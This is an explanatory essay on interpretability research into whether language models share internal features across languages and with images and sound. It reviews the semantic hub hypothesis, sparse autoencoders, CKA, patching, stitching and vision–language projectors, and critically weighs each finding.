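# Do images and sounds share features with text the way languages do?

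## What it means for languages, images and sounds to share features

Large language models are neural networks that learn from huge amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. Many also accept images and sound. The networks turn every input into lists of numbers, and interpretability researchers, who study how these networks work inside, try to find out what the numbers represent. One of their better-supported findings is that many concepts take largely the same internal form whether the text is in English, Japanese or Greek. Whether this also holds for concepts in photographs or recordings is less settled.

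Researchers call a kind of input, such as text, images or audio, a modality. Text in any language belongs to the same modality. In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, which appeared at the 2025 ICLR machine-learning conference, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) proposed that a model trained on several languages or modalities brings inputs with the same meaning close together in its middle layers. They stated the idea in a form that experiments can test.

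### Hidden states, features and encoders

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each token a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer then adds to the numbers in each token's vector, using that vector and those of earlier tokens. A token's vector after a given layer is called a hidden state. In the largest version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, each hidden state has 1,600 numbers. The model has 48 layers, so ten tokens produce 480 hidden states.

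A feature is a direction in this space of vectors that is active when a particular concept is present. Single numbers in a hidden state rarely have a clear meaning, because a network can pack in more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are almost at right angles. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to undo the packing. It rewrites a hidden state $x$ as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary:

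$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(x)$ is how active that feature is (zero or more) and $b$ is a constant. Training rewards a close reconstruction and penalises total activity, so most features are zero for any given token.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to the middle layer of Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. Their largest dictionary had about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 were active on a token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the layer's activity. By Anthropic's account, one feature responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Japanese, Chinese and Greek, and also to pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on text.

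That is about the plainest example of a shared feature, but it calls for caution because researchers usually name a feature after the inputs that activate it most strongly. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critique, objects that most of this feature's activations have nothing to do with the bridge. If a feature fires weakly on many things, a weak response to an image is poor evidence that image and text share the concept the feature is named after.

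Images and sound need one more component, an encoder, which is a network that turns an input into vectors. Engineers often train the encoder first, separately from the language model that will use it. The speech encoder wav2vec, for instance, learns from raw sound waves by predicting stretches hidden from it.

### Reading, comparing and changing hidden states

To choose its next token, a model multiplies its last hidden state by a table of output vectors, one for each token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same multiplication to a hidden state from an earlier layer, as if that layer were the last. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in a 2020 post, *interpreting GPT*. In one of the post's examples, GPT-2's input is "We train GPT-3, an aut", and the lens shows its guess changing from "oreceptor" to the correct "oregressive" in later layers.

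The lens works only where middle layers use the same coordinates as the last one. According to the post, a network could rotate its vectors at every layer and still compute exactly the same thing, but the lens would then return nonsense. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the lens fails on some models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo. So a hidden state that the lens can't read may still hold the meaning in question.

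Cosine similarity compares two vectors by the angle between them. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. In an invented model, each hidden state has only four numbers, for "dog", "car", "this is text" and "this is an image". The word *dog* gives (1, 0, 2, 0), the word *car* gives (0, 1, 2, 0) and a photo of a dog gives (1, 0, 0, 2). The word *dog* has a cosine similarity of 0.2 with the photo and 0.8 with the word *car*, even though the two words have only being text in common.

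Cosine similarity makes sense only for vectors in the same space. For two separate networks Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed centered kernel alignment, or CKA. Its trick is to compare items with each other inside each network first, and only then to compare the networks. Show photos of a dog, a wolf and a car to an image model, and their captions to a text model. If both place the dog near the wolf and far from the car, the score is high. With the two models' vectors for the same items as the rows of $X$ and $Y$, and each column shifted to have mean zero, the usual version is

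$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1, and rotating or uniformly rescaling either space leaves it unchanged. Its values have no everyday meaning, as *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) notes: a CKA of 0.6 does not mean that two models share 60% of anything.

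None of these measures shows that a model uses what the researcher has found. To test that, researchers have to intervene in a run and see how the output changes. One way is activation patching, which copies a hidden state from one run into another. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) had Llama 2 translate the word for "book" from German to Italian in one run and the word for "lemon" from French to Chinese in another. They then copied the hidden state at the last position of the book run into the lemon run, one layer at a time. When they copied it at any of layers 0 to 11, the model still answered "lemon" in Chinese. At layers 12 to 16 it answered *limone*, "lemon" in Italian, and from layer 17 on it answered *libro*, "book" in Italian. This suggests that the hidden state encoded the target language some layers before it encoded the concept.

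Steering adds a vector to a model's hidden states, whereas patching replaces one hidden state with another. Wu and colleagues took the difference between the hidden states for "Good" and "Bad" at a middle layer, scaled it and added it while the model continued some other text. The vector from the English words made a Spanish continuation more positive, as expected if the two languages share a direction for sentiment.

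### The semantic hub hypothesis

Wu and colleagues propose that a language model works in three stages. Early layers map the input into a common space, middle layers compute there, and the last layers turn the result into words. They argue against the view that a model keeps a separate region for each type of data and never brings the regions together.

Their first claim is that an input lies closer to its counterpart in another language or modality than to an unrelated input:

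$$\mathrm{sim}\big(M(w^{z_1}),\, M(w^{z_2})\big) > \mathrm{sim}\big(M(w^{z_1}),\, M(u^{z_2})\big)$$

$M$ gives the hidden state for an input, and sim is cosine similarity. For example, $w^{z_1}$ might be a photo, $w^{z_2}$ its caption and $u^{z_2}$ the caption of a different photo. The claim compares similarities because raw similarities between vectors with thousands of dimensions are hard to interpret on their own. A similarity of 0.7 may be high in one layer and ordinary in the next.

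This requirement is easy to meet. Both captions are text, so any general difference between photos and text affects both sides of the inequality alike. The inequality holds in the invented four-number model, where the dog photo scores 0.2 with the word *dog* and 0 with the word *car*, even though the word *dog* is far closer to the word *car* (0.8) than to the photo. A model can satisfy the inequality for every pair and still place images far from text. Wu and colleagues report that it holds for translations, for images with captions and for sounds with labels, so the size of the margin is more informative.

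The second claim is that the common space is anchored in the model's dominant language, the one that makes up most of its training data:

$$\mathrm{sim}\big(M(w^{z^\circ}),\, \mathrm{emb}(\tau^{z^*})\big) > \mathrm{sim}\big(M(w^{z^\circ}),\, \mathrm{emb}(\tau^{z^\circ})\big)$$

Here $z^*$ is the dominant language, $z^\circ$ is the language of the input, $\tau$ is the token that should come next and emb is its output vector. Suppose a model trained mostly on English is given the Chinese for "This paper is so hard to". Its middle-layer hidden state should be closer to the output vector of the English word "write" than to that of the Chinese word for it. If sim is the dot product, the closer word is the one with the higher probability under the logit lens.

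This form of the test does not work for images and sound in most models, because the models' vocabularies contain no tokens for a patch of an image or a moment of sound. For these inputs, Wu and colleagues tested only the first inequality, and used the logit lens to look for English words near individual patches and sounds. One of the two claims can also hold without the other, since a model with evenly mixed training data might have a common space without a dominant language to anchor it.

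The name comes from neuroscience. In the hub-and-spoke theory, separate brain regions (the spokes) handle what things look like, sound like and so on, and a hub in the anterior temporal lobes binds this information into concepts. Much of the evidence comes from semantic dementia, a disease in which those lobes waste away. *Drawing from name in semantic dementia reveals graded object knowledge representations* (Anand, Patterson and colleagues, 2024) describes drawings that 19 patients made when they heard the name of an animal or object. Within a year, one patient had begun to draw a duck with four legs. Patients' ability to name pictures, the reverse task, deteriorates in the same way. Over a year and a half, another patient called a picture of an elephant first "elephant", then "horse" twice, and finally "animal".

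Damage to a spoke has different effects. Lambon Ralph (2014), in *Neurocognitive insights on conceptual knowledge and its breakdown*, cites people with word deafness, who struggle to understand a spoken word but know all about the thing it names when they read the word or see a picture. Rival theories hold that links between sensory regions suffice without a hub, and *A Hierarchical Energy-Based Model for Multimodal Cognition* (2026) describes the case for a single hub as still actively debated. For language models, the term "hub" is an analogy. The brain evidence still sets a useful standard because it rests on damage in one place impairing every modality, which is closer to patching than to a similarity score.

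### Three claims that go by one name

*A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) observes that multilingual models represent sentences and their translations similarly. It adds that the same holds across modalities, so that if an image model represents two pictures similarly, a language model represents their captions similarly. The first claim is about a single model, while the second is about two models that were never connected. Both may be true, but they are different findings, and writing on this subject often conflates them with each other and with a third.

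*Shared features* means one model uses the same features for two kinds of input, as with the Golden Gate Bridge feature. *Matching arrangement* means two separately trained models arrange the same items in the same pattern, which CKA measures. *Interchangeable states* means a hidden state from one kind of input can replace a hidden state from the other and serve the same function.

Two hidden states can share a feature without being interchangeable. In the invented four-number model, the word *dog* and the photo of a dog both have a 1 in the "dog" place. Suppose a later layer produces the answer "dog" only when the "dog" and "text" numbers add up to more than 2.5. The word's numbers add up to 3, so the layer produces the answer. Patching in the photo's hidden state instead gives a sum of only 1, because the photo's "text" number is 0, so the layer doesn't produce the answer.

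Two models' representations can have the same arrangement without being interchangeable. Suppose an image model places a dog at (4, 1), a wolf at (4, −1) and a car at (−4, 0), and a text model has the same arrangement rotated by 180 degrees, with the dog at (−4, −1), the wolf at (−4, 1) and the car at (4, 0). All the distances between concepts match, and CKA is exactly 1. But the image model's point for the dog, used unchanged in the text model, is one unit from *car*.

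A half-turn would fix this, and researchers often allow such a correction. In model stitching, they join the first layers of one network to the last layers of another through a small trained map, then check whether the combined network still does its task. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) proves that a measure of matching arrangement, closely related to CKA, bounds the error after stitching. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021) notes that one network's states can sometimes replace another's even when the reverse fails. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) therefore requires a working map in each direction before calling two representations functionally similar.

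A trained map can succeed even when two networks have no features to share. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) stitched a network trained only on plain patches of colour into one that recognises handwritten digits in grey images with 99.0% accuracy. They trained and tested the connecting map on colour patches alone, and the combination sorted the colours with 100% accuracy at every layer they tried. Random noise in ten clusters, one per class, worked as well. The map had learned only which cluster to send to which output. Success through a trained map is therefore much weaker evidence of shared features than success by direct replacement.

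Wu and colleagues stress that their hypothesis concerns one model and doesn't require such a map. That is clear enough for text, but many image and audio models already contain a map in the form of a projector, a small trained network that carries the encoder's vectors into the language model's input space.

### Why images and sound might be different

Findings about languages might not apply to images and sounds, for four reasons. First, images and sounds are continuous signals, whereas all written languages reach the model as tokens from one fixed list. Second, images and sounds usually pass through encoders trained separately from the language model, whereas languages share the same layers from the start of training. Third, in systems that embed images and text in a joint space, the image and text embeddings occupy separate regions, which is known as the modality gap. Fourth, a translation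 can usually keep most of what a sentence means, but a picture or recording can carry content that no caption expresses, such as the exact shape of a face or the timbre of a voice.

Before looking at any result, a reader has to decide which of the three claims it tests, because even strong evidence for a matching arrangement is not evidence that one model uses the same features. For the replacement claim, the reader also has to decide whether a trained map is allowed and, if so, how flexible it can be and whether it must work in both directions.

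The fair standard for how much images or sounds share with text is how much two languages share on the same test, in the same model where possible, compared with equally unrelated inputs. Complete overlap would be too strict a standard, because multilingual models also keep some information specific to each language. Dumas and colleagues describe one way this could work: a hidden state might be the sum of a concept part and a language part at right angles to each other, so that either can change without the other. An image could fit the same scheme, with a modality part in place of the language part.

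## How much languages share, and how that was shown

Inside a language model, a sentence and its translation share far more than two unrelated sentences do, but nobody has found that they overlap completely. The amount of overlap also depends on the test, so comparing images and sounds with text requires a separate standard for each of the three claims: shared features, matching arrangement and interchangeable states.

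### Reading Chinese by way of English

*Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of whether a model trained mostly on English translates other languages into English internally. It examined Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. English made up 89.7% of the model's training text and Chinese only 0.13%, though that was still 2.6 billion tokens.

Wendler and colleagues used prompts with one obvious answer. One prompt listed four French words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth, *fleur*, without one. They applied the logit lens at every layer. In the middle layers, the most probable next word was the English "flower", and the Chinese word overtook it only near the end. In the largest version of Llama 2, which has 80 layers, neither language stood out in the first 40. English then led until layer 70, and Chinese led from layer 71 on.

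Wendler and colleagues interpret the middle layers as holding concepts that lie closer to English words than to words of other languages, although the result looks like translation through English. The logit lens picks up only the part of a hidden state that affects the probabilities of the next word, and that part was small until layer 70. The tasks were also very simple: translating a word, repeating a word or filling a gap in a sentence. When the model only had to repeat a Chinese word, the probability of Chinese rose as early as that of English.

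Wu and colleagues found the same pattern in ordinary text. They ran the 32-layer version of Llama 3 on 1,000 passages from Chinese Wikipedia and compared the probability of the actual next word with that of its English translation. In the early layers, neither word was more probable than chance. After layer 17, the English word was more probable until layer 31.

Which language dominates the middle layers depends on the training data. In Baichuan-2, which was trained mainly on Chinese, the direction reversed, and the middle-layer representations of English text were closer to Chinese words. BLOOM was trained on a more even mixture of languages, and no language clearly dominated its middle layers, where the nearest tokens were mostly symbols with no clear meaning.

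The other test by Wu and colleagues suggests that BLOOM has a common space, though it would seem to have none judging by the lens alone. They took 5,260 English sentences with professional Chinese translations and compared the hidden states at the last token of each. The raw cosine similarities were high, but unrelated sentences can score high too, so at each layer they subtracted the average similarity between sentences that were not translations of each other. Translations were still more similar than this baseline, most clearly in the middle layers, including in BLOOM.

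*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports similar results from models retrained with different proportions of English. The models formed shared representations even when no language was dominant. A dominant language seems to determine which words lie near the shared space, but not whether that space exists.

Steering gives some evidence that models use the common space. Wu and colleagues added their "Good" minus "Bad" vector at layer 17 while Llama 3 continued 1,000 Spanish and 1,000 Chinese openings, and a separate classifier scored the sentiment of the continuations. The vector from English words shifted sentiment about as well as vectors from words in the text's own language, mostly with little loss of fluency or relevance. In Llama 2, the English words sometimes worked better. When the aim was to make Spanish text more negative, the English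 pair lowered the mean sentiment score from 0.144 to 0.097, while the Spanish pair lowered it only to 0.143. But good versus bad is a very coarse distinction, so these results provide little evidence about finer ones.

### Features that several languages use

Cosine similarity compares whole hidden states, whereas a sparse autoencoder can show which parts of them two languages share. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders to look for features such as plural or past tense in 23 languages. They studied Llama 3, whose training text was over 90% English, and Aya 23, a model built for those 23 languages.

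For each language and grammatical concept, the researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that detects the concept from the model's middle layer. They then listed the 32 features with the most influence on each probe and compared the lists across languages. For some concepts, the features on every language's list made up as much as 50% of all the distinct features listed. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. As a rough comparison, two different grammatical concepts shared 13.9% of their multilingual features on average. Llama 3 and Aya 23 gave similar results, which is further evidence that sharing doesn't require a balanced training mixture.

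Brinkmann and colleagues then removed features to see whether the probes relied on them. When they removed every feature that appeared on the lists of at least two languages, the probes' average accuracy in Llama 3 fell to 61%, which they describe as near chance. Removing only the most multilingual quarter of these features lowered it to 64%, so the probes relied mostly on a small group of widely shared features. These percentages measure the probes' accuracy, so they don't show that Llama 3 itself would start making grammatical mistakes.

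A second experiment examined the model's own output. While Llama 3 translated between English, French, German and Turkish, Brinkmann and colleagues changed the strength of a single shared feature. This was often enough to change a translation from present to past tense, for example, and it rarely disturbed other grammatical properties. For some concepts, one feature was not enough. The researchers also had to tune the strength for each concept and language, often setting it well beyond the feature's normal range, and some translations became nonsense. Some features with a strong effect on a probe had much less effect on the translations.

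Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. When Claude 3.5 Haiku is asked for the opposite of "small", the same core features for smallness and oppositeness are active whatever the language of the question. They activate a concept of largeness, which later features turn into a word in that language.

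To measure this proportion, the researchers recorded which features were active anywhere in a paragraph and in its translation, then divided the number active in both by the number active in either. They used unrelated paragraphs as the baseline. The larger model's advantage was greatest for pairs of languages that don't share an alphabet, such as English and Chinese. In another experiment, they used the "synonym" features from an English prompt to replace the "antonym" features in a French or Chinese one. The model then gave a synonym in that prompt's language, although the researchers had to set the new features to several times their natural strength.

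### One language per model

Sharing features between languages saves space in a single model, which has limited capacity. This reason for sharing doesn't apply to two models trained separately. In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) asked whether such models still arrange their features the same way. Within text, this is the closest equivalent to comparing a language model with an image model that was never connected to it.

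Zhou and colleagues used the Goldfish models, a family of small networks with the same design, each trained on roughly 1,000 megabytes of text in a single language. The nine languages they used form 36 pairs. Stray English in the other languages' training text might have linked the models, so they checked samples of that text and found at most 0.1% English.

For each pair, they ran the two models on translations of the same sentences. They averaged the hidden states over each sentence, with more weight on later tokens, and computed CKA. On FLORES, a widely used collection of translated sentences, the last layers scored 0.78 on average. When they shuffled the sentences on one side so that each was paired with the wrong translation, the score fell to 0.17. Shuffling changes neither the models nor the sentences, so the drop must come from losing the match in meaning.

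Distant languages agreed less. English scored 0.82 with German and 0.81 with French, while Chinese scored 0.64 with Arabic and 0.65 with Hindi. Across the 36 pairs, difference in syntax was the best predictor of the score, with a rank correlation of −0.64. It's unclear how steeply agreement falls with distance, because the paper's appendix gives different values for what appears to be the same measurement. There, English and French score 0.86, Chinese and Arabic score 0.77, and the averages are about 0.80 for matched sentences and 0.24 for shuffled ones.

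Agreement rose steadily as the training data grew from 5 to 1,000 megabytes. It also doesn't depend on the models sharing the Goldfish design. Among five larger models from different research groups, for English, Chinese, Portuguese, Polish and Italian, agreement averaged 0.71 for matched sentences and 0.18 for shuffled ones.

The results depend heavily on the measure, though. When Zhou and colleagues compared individual words with their counterparts in the translation, CKA on FLORES was only 0.38, against 0.03 after shuffling. In *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space*, Zada, Nastase and colleagues (2025) used another measure on separately trained English, French and Chinese versions of BERT, an older kind of language model. They ran the models on *The Little Prince*, about 1,650 sentences in each language. They fitted a rotation from one model's space to another's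 on half the sentences, then correlated the rotated states with the second model's actual states on the other half. The correlation was on average just 0.115 higher than for untrained models, and 0.154 higher in the best layers. English and French were again the closest pair.

Languages might seem to share very little judging only by the correlation of 0.115, or nearly everything judging only by the CKA of 0.78. An image–text score can be compared with either number only if it was computed with the same measure, the same kind of averaging and the same shuffled control.

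### From an English model into a German one

To test whether one model can use another's hidden states, Zhou and colleagues mapped between the two models' spaces using only an orthogonal map, which is a rotation, possibly with a reflection. Such a map preserves all distances and angles, so unlike the flexible map in Smith and colleagues' colour-patch experiment, it can't create structure that the original hidden states lack.

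For each pair of languages, the rotation was fitted on about 4,000 sentences and their translations. On sentences not used for fitting, the state nearest to the rotated one belonged to the correct translation in 88.7% of cases, compared with 0.2% without the rotation. More flexible maps landed closer to the target states on average but found the correct translation less often, in about 81% of cases.

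The final experiment moves a fact from one model to the other. Suppose the English model reads "The capital of France is" and the German model reads the same sentence about Spain. Zhou and colleagues took the English model's hidden state at "France", rotated it, and substituted it for the German model's state at the word for Spain, at every layer from a chosen starting point to the end. If the rotated state still represents France, the German model should become more likely to answer "Paris". This happened in 85% of 870 combinations of countries.

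For this figure, a case counted as a success if the probability of the first piece of the new capital's name rose at all. A rise from 1% to 2% for Paris would count even if Madrid stayed at 90%. The paper describes the result as flipping the German model's prediction, but this score can't establish that the top answer changed.

Random states with the same overall statistics as the English ones succeeded about half the time on this score, and English states without the rotation did worse. Inserting the German model's own state for the other country succeeded in 98% of cases, which is the practical ceiling. German gave the best results of the five target languages. Across French, German, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese, the rotated states succeeded in 66–85% of cases, with ceilings between 76% and 98%.

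For these results, Zhou and colleagues had picked the starting layer that worked best for each language. With the start fixed at layer 2, the score for capitals in German was 79.7%. They used the same fixed layer and the same rotation to test six other relations between the English and German models (all figures are percentages of successful cases):

| Relation (number of cases) | German model's own state | Rotated English state | Random state |
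|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital (870) | 97.6 | 79.7 | 48.5 |
| City to country (870) | 96.2 | 74.7 | 43.3 |
| Landmark to city (450) | 76.7 | 60.7 | 38.9 |
| Country to continent (398) | 87.9 | 53.3 | 5.3 |
| Work to author (132) | 54.5 | 47.0 | 17.4 |
| Work to composer (56) | 75.0 | 78.6 | 64.3 |
| Invention to inventor (56) | 55.4 | 69.6 | 39.3 |

The success rate means little without the last column, which gives the rate for random states. The 53.3% for continents is far above the 5.3% for random states. The rate for composers is higher, at 78.6%, but random states already reach 64.3%. The rates for the two smallest sets exceed their supposed ceilings, which suggests that these figures are mostly noise.

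I think the experiment's greatest strength is that Zhou and colleagues didn't fit the rotation to the task. They fitted it on averages over whole sentences, and it still carried information about a single country name in the middle of a prompt. But they needed translations to fit it, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone could match the two models without paired examples. They also didn't test longer answers or free text.

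### What languages keep separate

Within one model, most of the sharing is in the middle layers. In Anthropic's comparison of paragraphs and translations, the features in the first and last layers were mostly specific to one language. Zada and colleagues found a similar pattern in a version of BERT trained on about 100 languages: similarity between translations rose up to layer eight and then fell. This is expected because the first layers have to build words from language-specific tokens and the last layers have to produce such tokens. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, changing a small set of language features in the final layers was enough to switch the language of the output.

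In Claude 3.5 Haiku's middle layers, the shared features for "large" have stronger direct connections to the English words for it than to those in other languages, so English acts as a kind of default. Brinkmann and colleagues likewise expect grammatical concepts in models like Llama 3 to lean towards how English handles them.

So if images and sounds had separate early layers, leaned towards English words and shared at most half the features with text, they would still share about as much with text as languages share with each other.

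Some languages differ more than others, so the choice of pair matters. A photograph and its caption differ in form at least as much as Chinese and Arabic do, so distant pairs are a fairer comparison than English and French. For replacement, the standard depends on whether the two kinds of input share a model. Even languages needed a rotation fitted on translations between separate models, but within one model, Dumas and colleagues moved a concept from one translation prompt to another by copying the hidden state unchanged.

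## How words, images and sound enter a model

Languages have an advantage over images and sounds in sharing features with text, even before a model's first layer processes the input. The size of this advantage is easiest to see with one concept, such as a dog, which can enter a model as an English word, a Finnish word, a photograph or a bark.

### One dog, four inputs

A tokeniser splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. In *NeoMME*, Lac and Wu (2026) built a vocabulary of 131,072 entries from text in 21 languages, mathematics and code. The tokeniser splits a word without its own entry into smaller entries, in the worst case single bytes. The English word *dog* is common enough to be one token in most models. The Finnish equivalent, *koira*, often takes two or three, and in a tokeniser of this kind it can't take more than five, because each of its five letters is one byte.

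The model looks up *dog* in a table and gets the same vector wherever the word occurs, so the input already identifies the concept. If the Finnish word *koira* is split into pieces, no piece on its own means "dog". The meaning can first appear at the last piece, after a layer has combined it with the others.

Engineers cut photographs into squares called patches, since photographs have no words to look up. *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (Shukor, Fini and colleagues, 2025) describes resizing each image to 224 by 224 pixels and cutting it into patches of 14 by 14. That gives 256 patches of 588 numbers each, with three colour values per pixel. Other designs described below turn one image into 2 to 1,024 vectors, so the count depends much more on the design than on the picture. A single patch may show some fur, half an ear or only grass, and its meaning becomes readable only after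 several layers of the model have combined it with its neighbours.

The bark starts as a sound wave, often stored as 16,000 numbers per second. In *When Does Sharing Work?*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) first convert the wave into a spectrogram, a table of the strength of 128 frequency bands at each moment. A small network then makes one token from every two time steps, up to 512 tokens per recording. Length is a particular problem for speech, because a spoken word usually takes far more tokens than a written one.

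In most systems, an encoder combines the parts of a photo or recording before the language model receives anything, so a dog in either can first be read from the encoder. The vectors that represent a dog in a photo may not belong to the patches that show it, though. Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, took text features such as "cat" and checked whether the image patch that most activated each one lay on the object. It did in 93% of cases with DINOv2, an encoder trained without captions, but in only 20% with CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with captions. In a model built on CLIP, the vector for a patch of grass may therefore represent the dog.

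### What languages have in common before the first layer

The most basic difference between text and images is that written symbols recur exactly. If each of the 588 numbers in an image patch can take 256 values, the number of possible patches has more than 1,400 digits, and two photographs of the same dog will almost never share a patch.

Languages also share some symbols. Lac and Wu's tokeniser splits every number into digits, so "1984" is the same four tokens in an English text and a Finnish one. Names such as "Helsinki" often match as well, and related languages have many word pieces in common. A model starts from the same vector for "Helsinki" whether it is learning from Finnish or English text. Shared tokens therefore link the two languages, but no image patch links a photograph to a sentence in this way.

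Every written language is also a one-dimensional sequence, while an image is a grid and a sound unfolds in time. Models have to represent these differences. Lac and Wu give the fifth text token the position (5, 5) but give an image patch its row and column. Sun and colleagues give a piece of sound its time in seconds.

Finally, a language model has the same task in every language, predicting the next token. Image encoders have other tasks, such as sorting photos into categories, matching them with captions or filling in hidden parts. Sharing a task may matter more than sharing weights, since Zhou and colleagues' single-language models had the same task but no weights in common, and they still arranged translations alike.

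### Only text has to come out again

Many multimodal models, even native ones that learn from text and images together from the start, take in images but produce only text. In *More Than Seeing*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026; not the team behind the semantic hub hypothesis) trained such native models and scored their predictions only at text tokens.

After the last piece of *koira*, a model has to produce the next Finnish token, so its final layers must convert any shared representation back into Finnish. The model doesn't have to do this kind of conversion at an image patch, because the last layer's output there usually goes unused and the hidden states affect training only when later text positions draw on them. The final stage of the semantic hub hypothesis, in which the model turns shared concepts back into the form of the input, therefore has no counterpart for images in these models.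 As a result, image states could stay close to English features up to the last layer, while Finnish states could not, even if images share no more with English than Finnish does.

*More Than Seeing* also tested how image content affects the rest of the model. At each of six sizes, from 71 million to 3 billion active parameters, it compared two versions trained on the same text in the same order. One version received the image patches, and the other received the same blank vector in place of every patch. On text that came with images, the blanks raised the prediction error by 3.35% with the least compute and 8.09% with the most. On plain text, the difference was never more than 0.13% in either direction and averaged almost exactly zero.

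So a model can learn to use images in shared weights at no cost to its text predictions. This is weak evidence about shared features, however. A model with separate "dog" features for photos and for text could give this result. So could a model with common ones, if its 250 billion tokens of plain text had already taught it nearly everything about dogs that helps to predict text. (Image training did improve some spatial tasks posed in words.)

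### A projector between two finished networks

The simplest way to add images to a language model is to connect two finished networks. Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022), in *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, froze an image encoder and GPT-J, a text model with six billion parameters, and trained only one linear layer between them:

$$e_i = P\,v_i$$

With a version of CLIP as the encoder, each photo gives 144 vectors $v_i$ of 3,072 numbers. The matrix $P$ turns each one into a vector $e_i$ of 4,096 numbers, which GPT-J receives as if it were a token's vector. Merullo and colleagues adjusted $P$ until GPT-J produced suitable captions. $P$ has about 12.6 million entries, roughly 0.2% of GPT-J's size, and can only rotate, stretch and drop directions.

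The encoders compared differed in how much contact with language they had during training. CLIP learned from captions, NFRN50 from category labels, and BEIT only from images with parts hidden. On about 37,000 photos of 50 kinds of animal, a caption counted as correct if it named the right animal. The caption scores in the last column come from a separate set of images and measure overlap with captions written by people.

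| Encoder | Contact with language | Right animal named | Caption score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Captions | 59% | 43.9 |
| NFRN50 | Category labels | 43% | 28.5 |
| BEIT | None | 13% | 18.9 |
| NFRN50, untrained | None | 0.4% | 5.0 |

When BEIT named the wrong animal, it usually named a similar one. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how near two words are in a taxonomy, its wrong answers scored 0.8 against the right ones, as did CLIP's and NFRN50's. These scores are high partly because all 50 animals are mammals. BEIT's own vectors also group animals by visible traits such as flippers or watery surroundings, whereas CLIP's and NFRN50's group them by species. Simple classifiers trained directly on the vectors confirmed that BEIT's hold less detail about categories, so the linear layer is not the only source of its mistakes.

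BEIT's vectors conveyed too little about an image for GPT-J to answer questions about it. Even after four worked examples, GPT-J answered 31.7% of questions correctly with BEIT's vectors and 37.0% with no image. Captions can also make the method look better than it is, because a language model that gets "the beach" right may go on to mention a sandcastle without visual evidence. The number of vectors per image also varied between encoders, from 2 for NFRN50 to 196 for BEIT, and Merullo and colleagues did not control for this.

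### Translation or shared structure

LLaVA, a 2023 model whose design many others follow, has the same three parts: an encoder, a projector and a language model. Its developers also trained the language model itself on images. In both designs, training adjusts the projector in whatever way helps the language model produce the right text. If image and text states lie close together after training, the projector may be the reason.

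Merullo and colleagues' test with an untrained encoder rules out the simplest version of this worry, that the projector $P$ identifies the animals by itself. The encoder's vectors must already separate them. But $P$ may still work like the map in Smith and colleagues' colour-patch experiment, by learning only where to send each group. With 3,072 dimensions, it could learn a separate direction for each of dogs, wolves and cars, and send each to whatever makes GPT-J write the right word, even if the encoder placed dogs next to cars.

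A fairer test would train the projector on photos that show no dogs and captions that mention none. If GPT-J still wrote "dog" when given a photo of a dog, the projector couldn't have learned that pairing, and the two networks must place dogs similarly in relation to other things. Another test would restrict the projector to a rotation, as Zhou and colleagues did between languages. Merullo and colleagues did neither, so their results show that a linear translation exists but only suggest that the structure is shared.

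Research on stitching gives more reason for caution. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) found that small image classifiers could still work well when the map fed the output of a late layer in one network into a much earlier layer of another. They suspect that the map produces states that happen to give similar results but differ from those the receiving layers normally receive. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) therefore examines a stricter alternative, fitting the map to match the states themselves, regardless of the final output. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* likewise warns that checking only the output can hide differences in what the two networks' states distinguish.

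Images seem to share features with text in a similar way. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, joined a frozen CLIP to a frozen Gemma 2 with a linear projector. They used sparse autoencoders trained on Gemma's text states to look for text features in the image states. The match became good only around layer 18 of 26, so the projector's vectors worked without resembling ordinary text states. The sparse autoencoders may account for part of this delay. *LatentLens* (2026) compares image states with the states of words inside sentences, such as "clocks" in "stone tower with gold clocks", because a hidden state that matches no isolated word may still match a word in context.

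The clearest evidence that a projector can create a shared space comes from Kravets and colleagues. They too froze both networks, but while training the projector they added a penalty for image states that a text autoencoder reconstructs badly:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{l \in M} \lVert \mathrm{SAE}_l(e^l) - e^l \rVert^2$$

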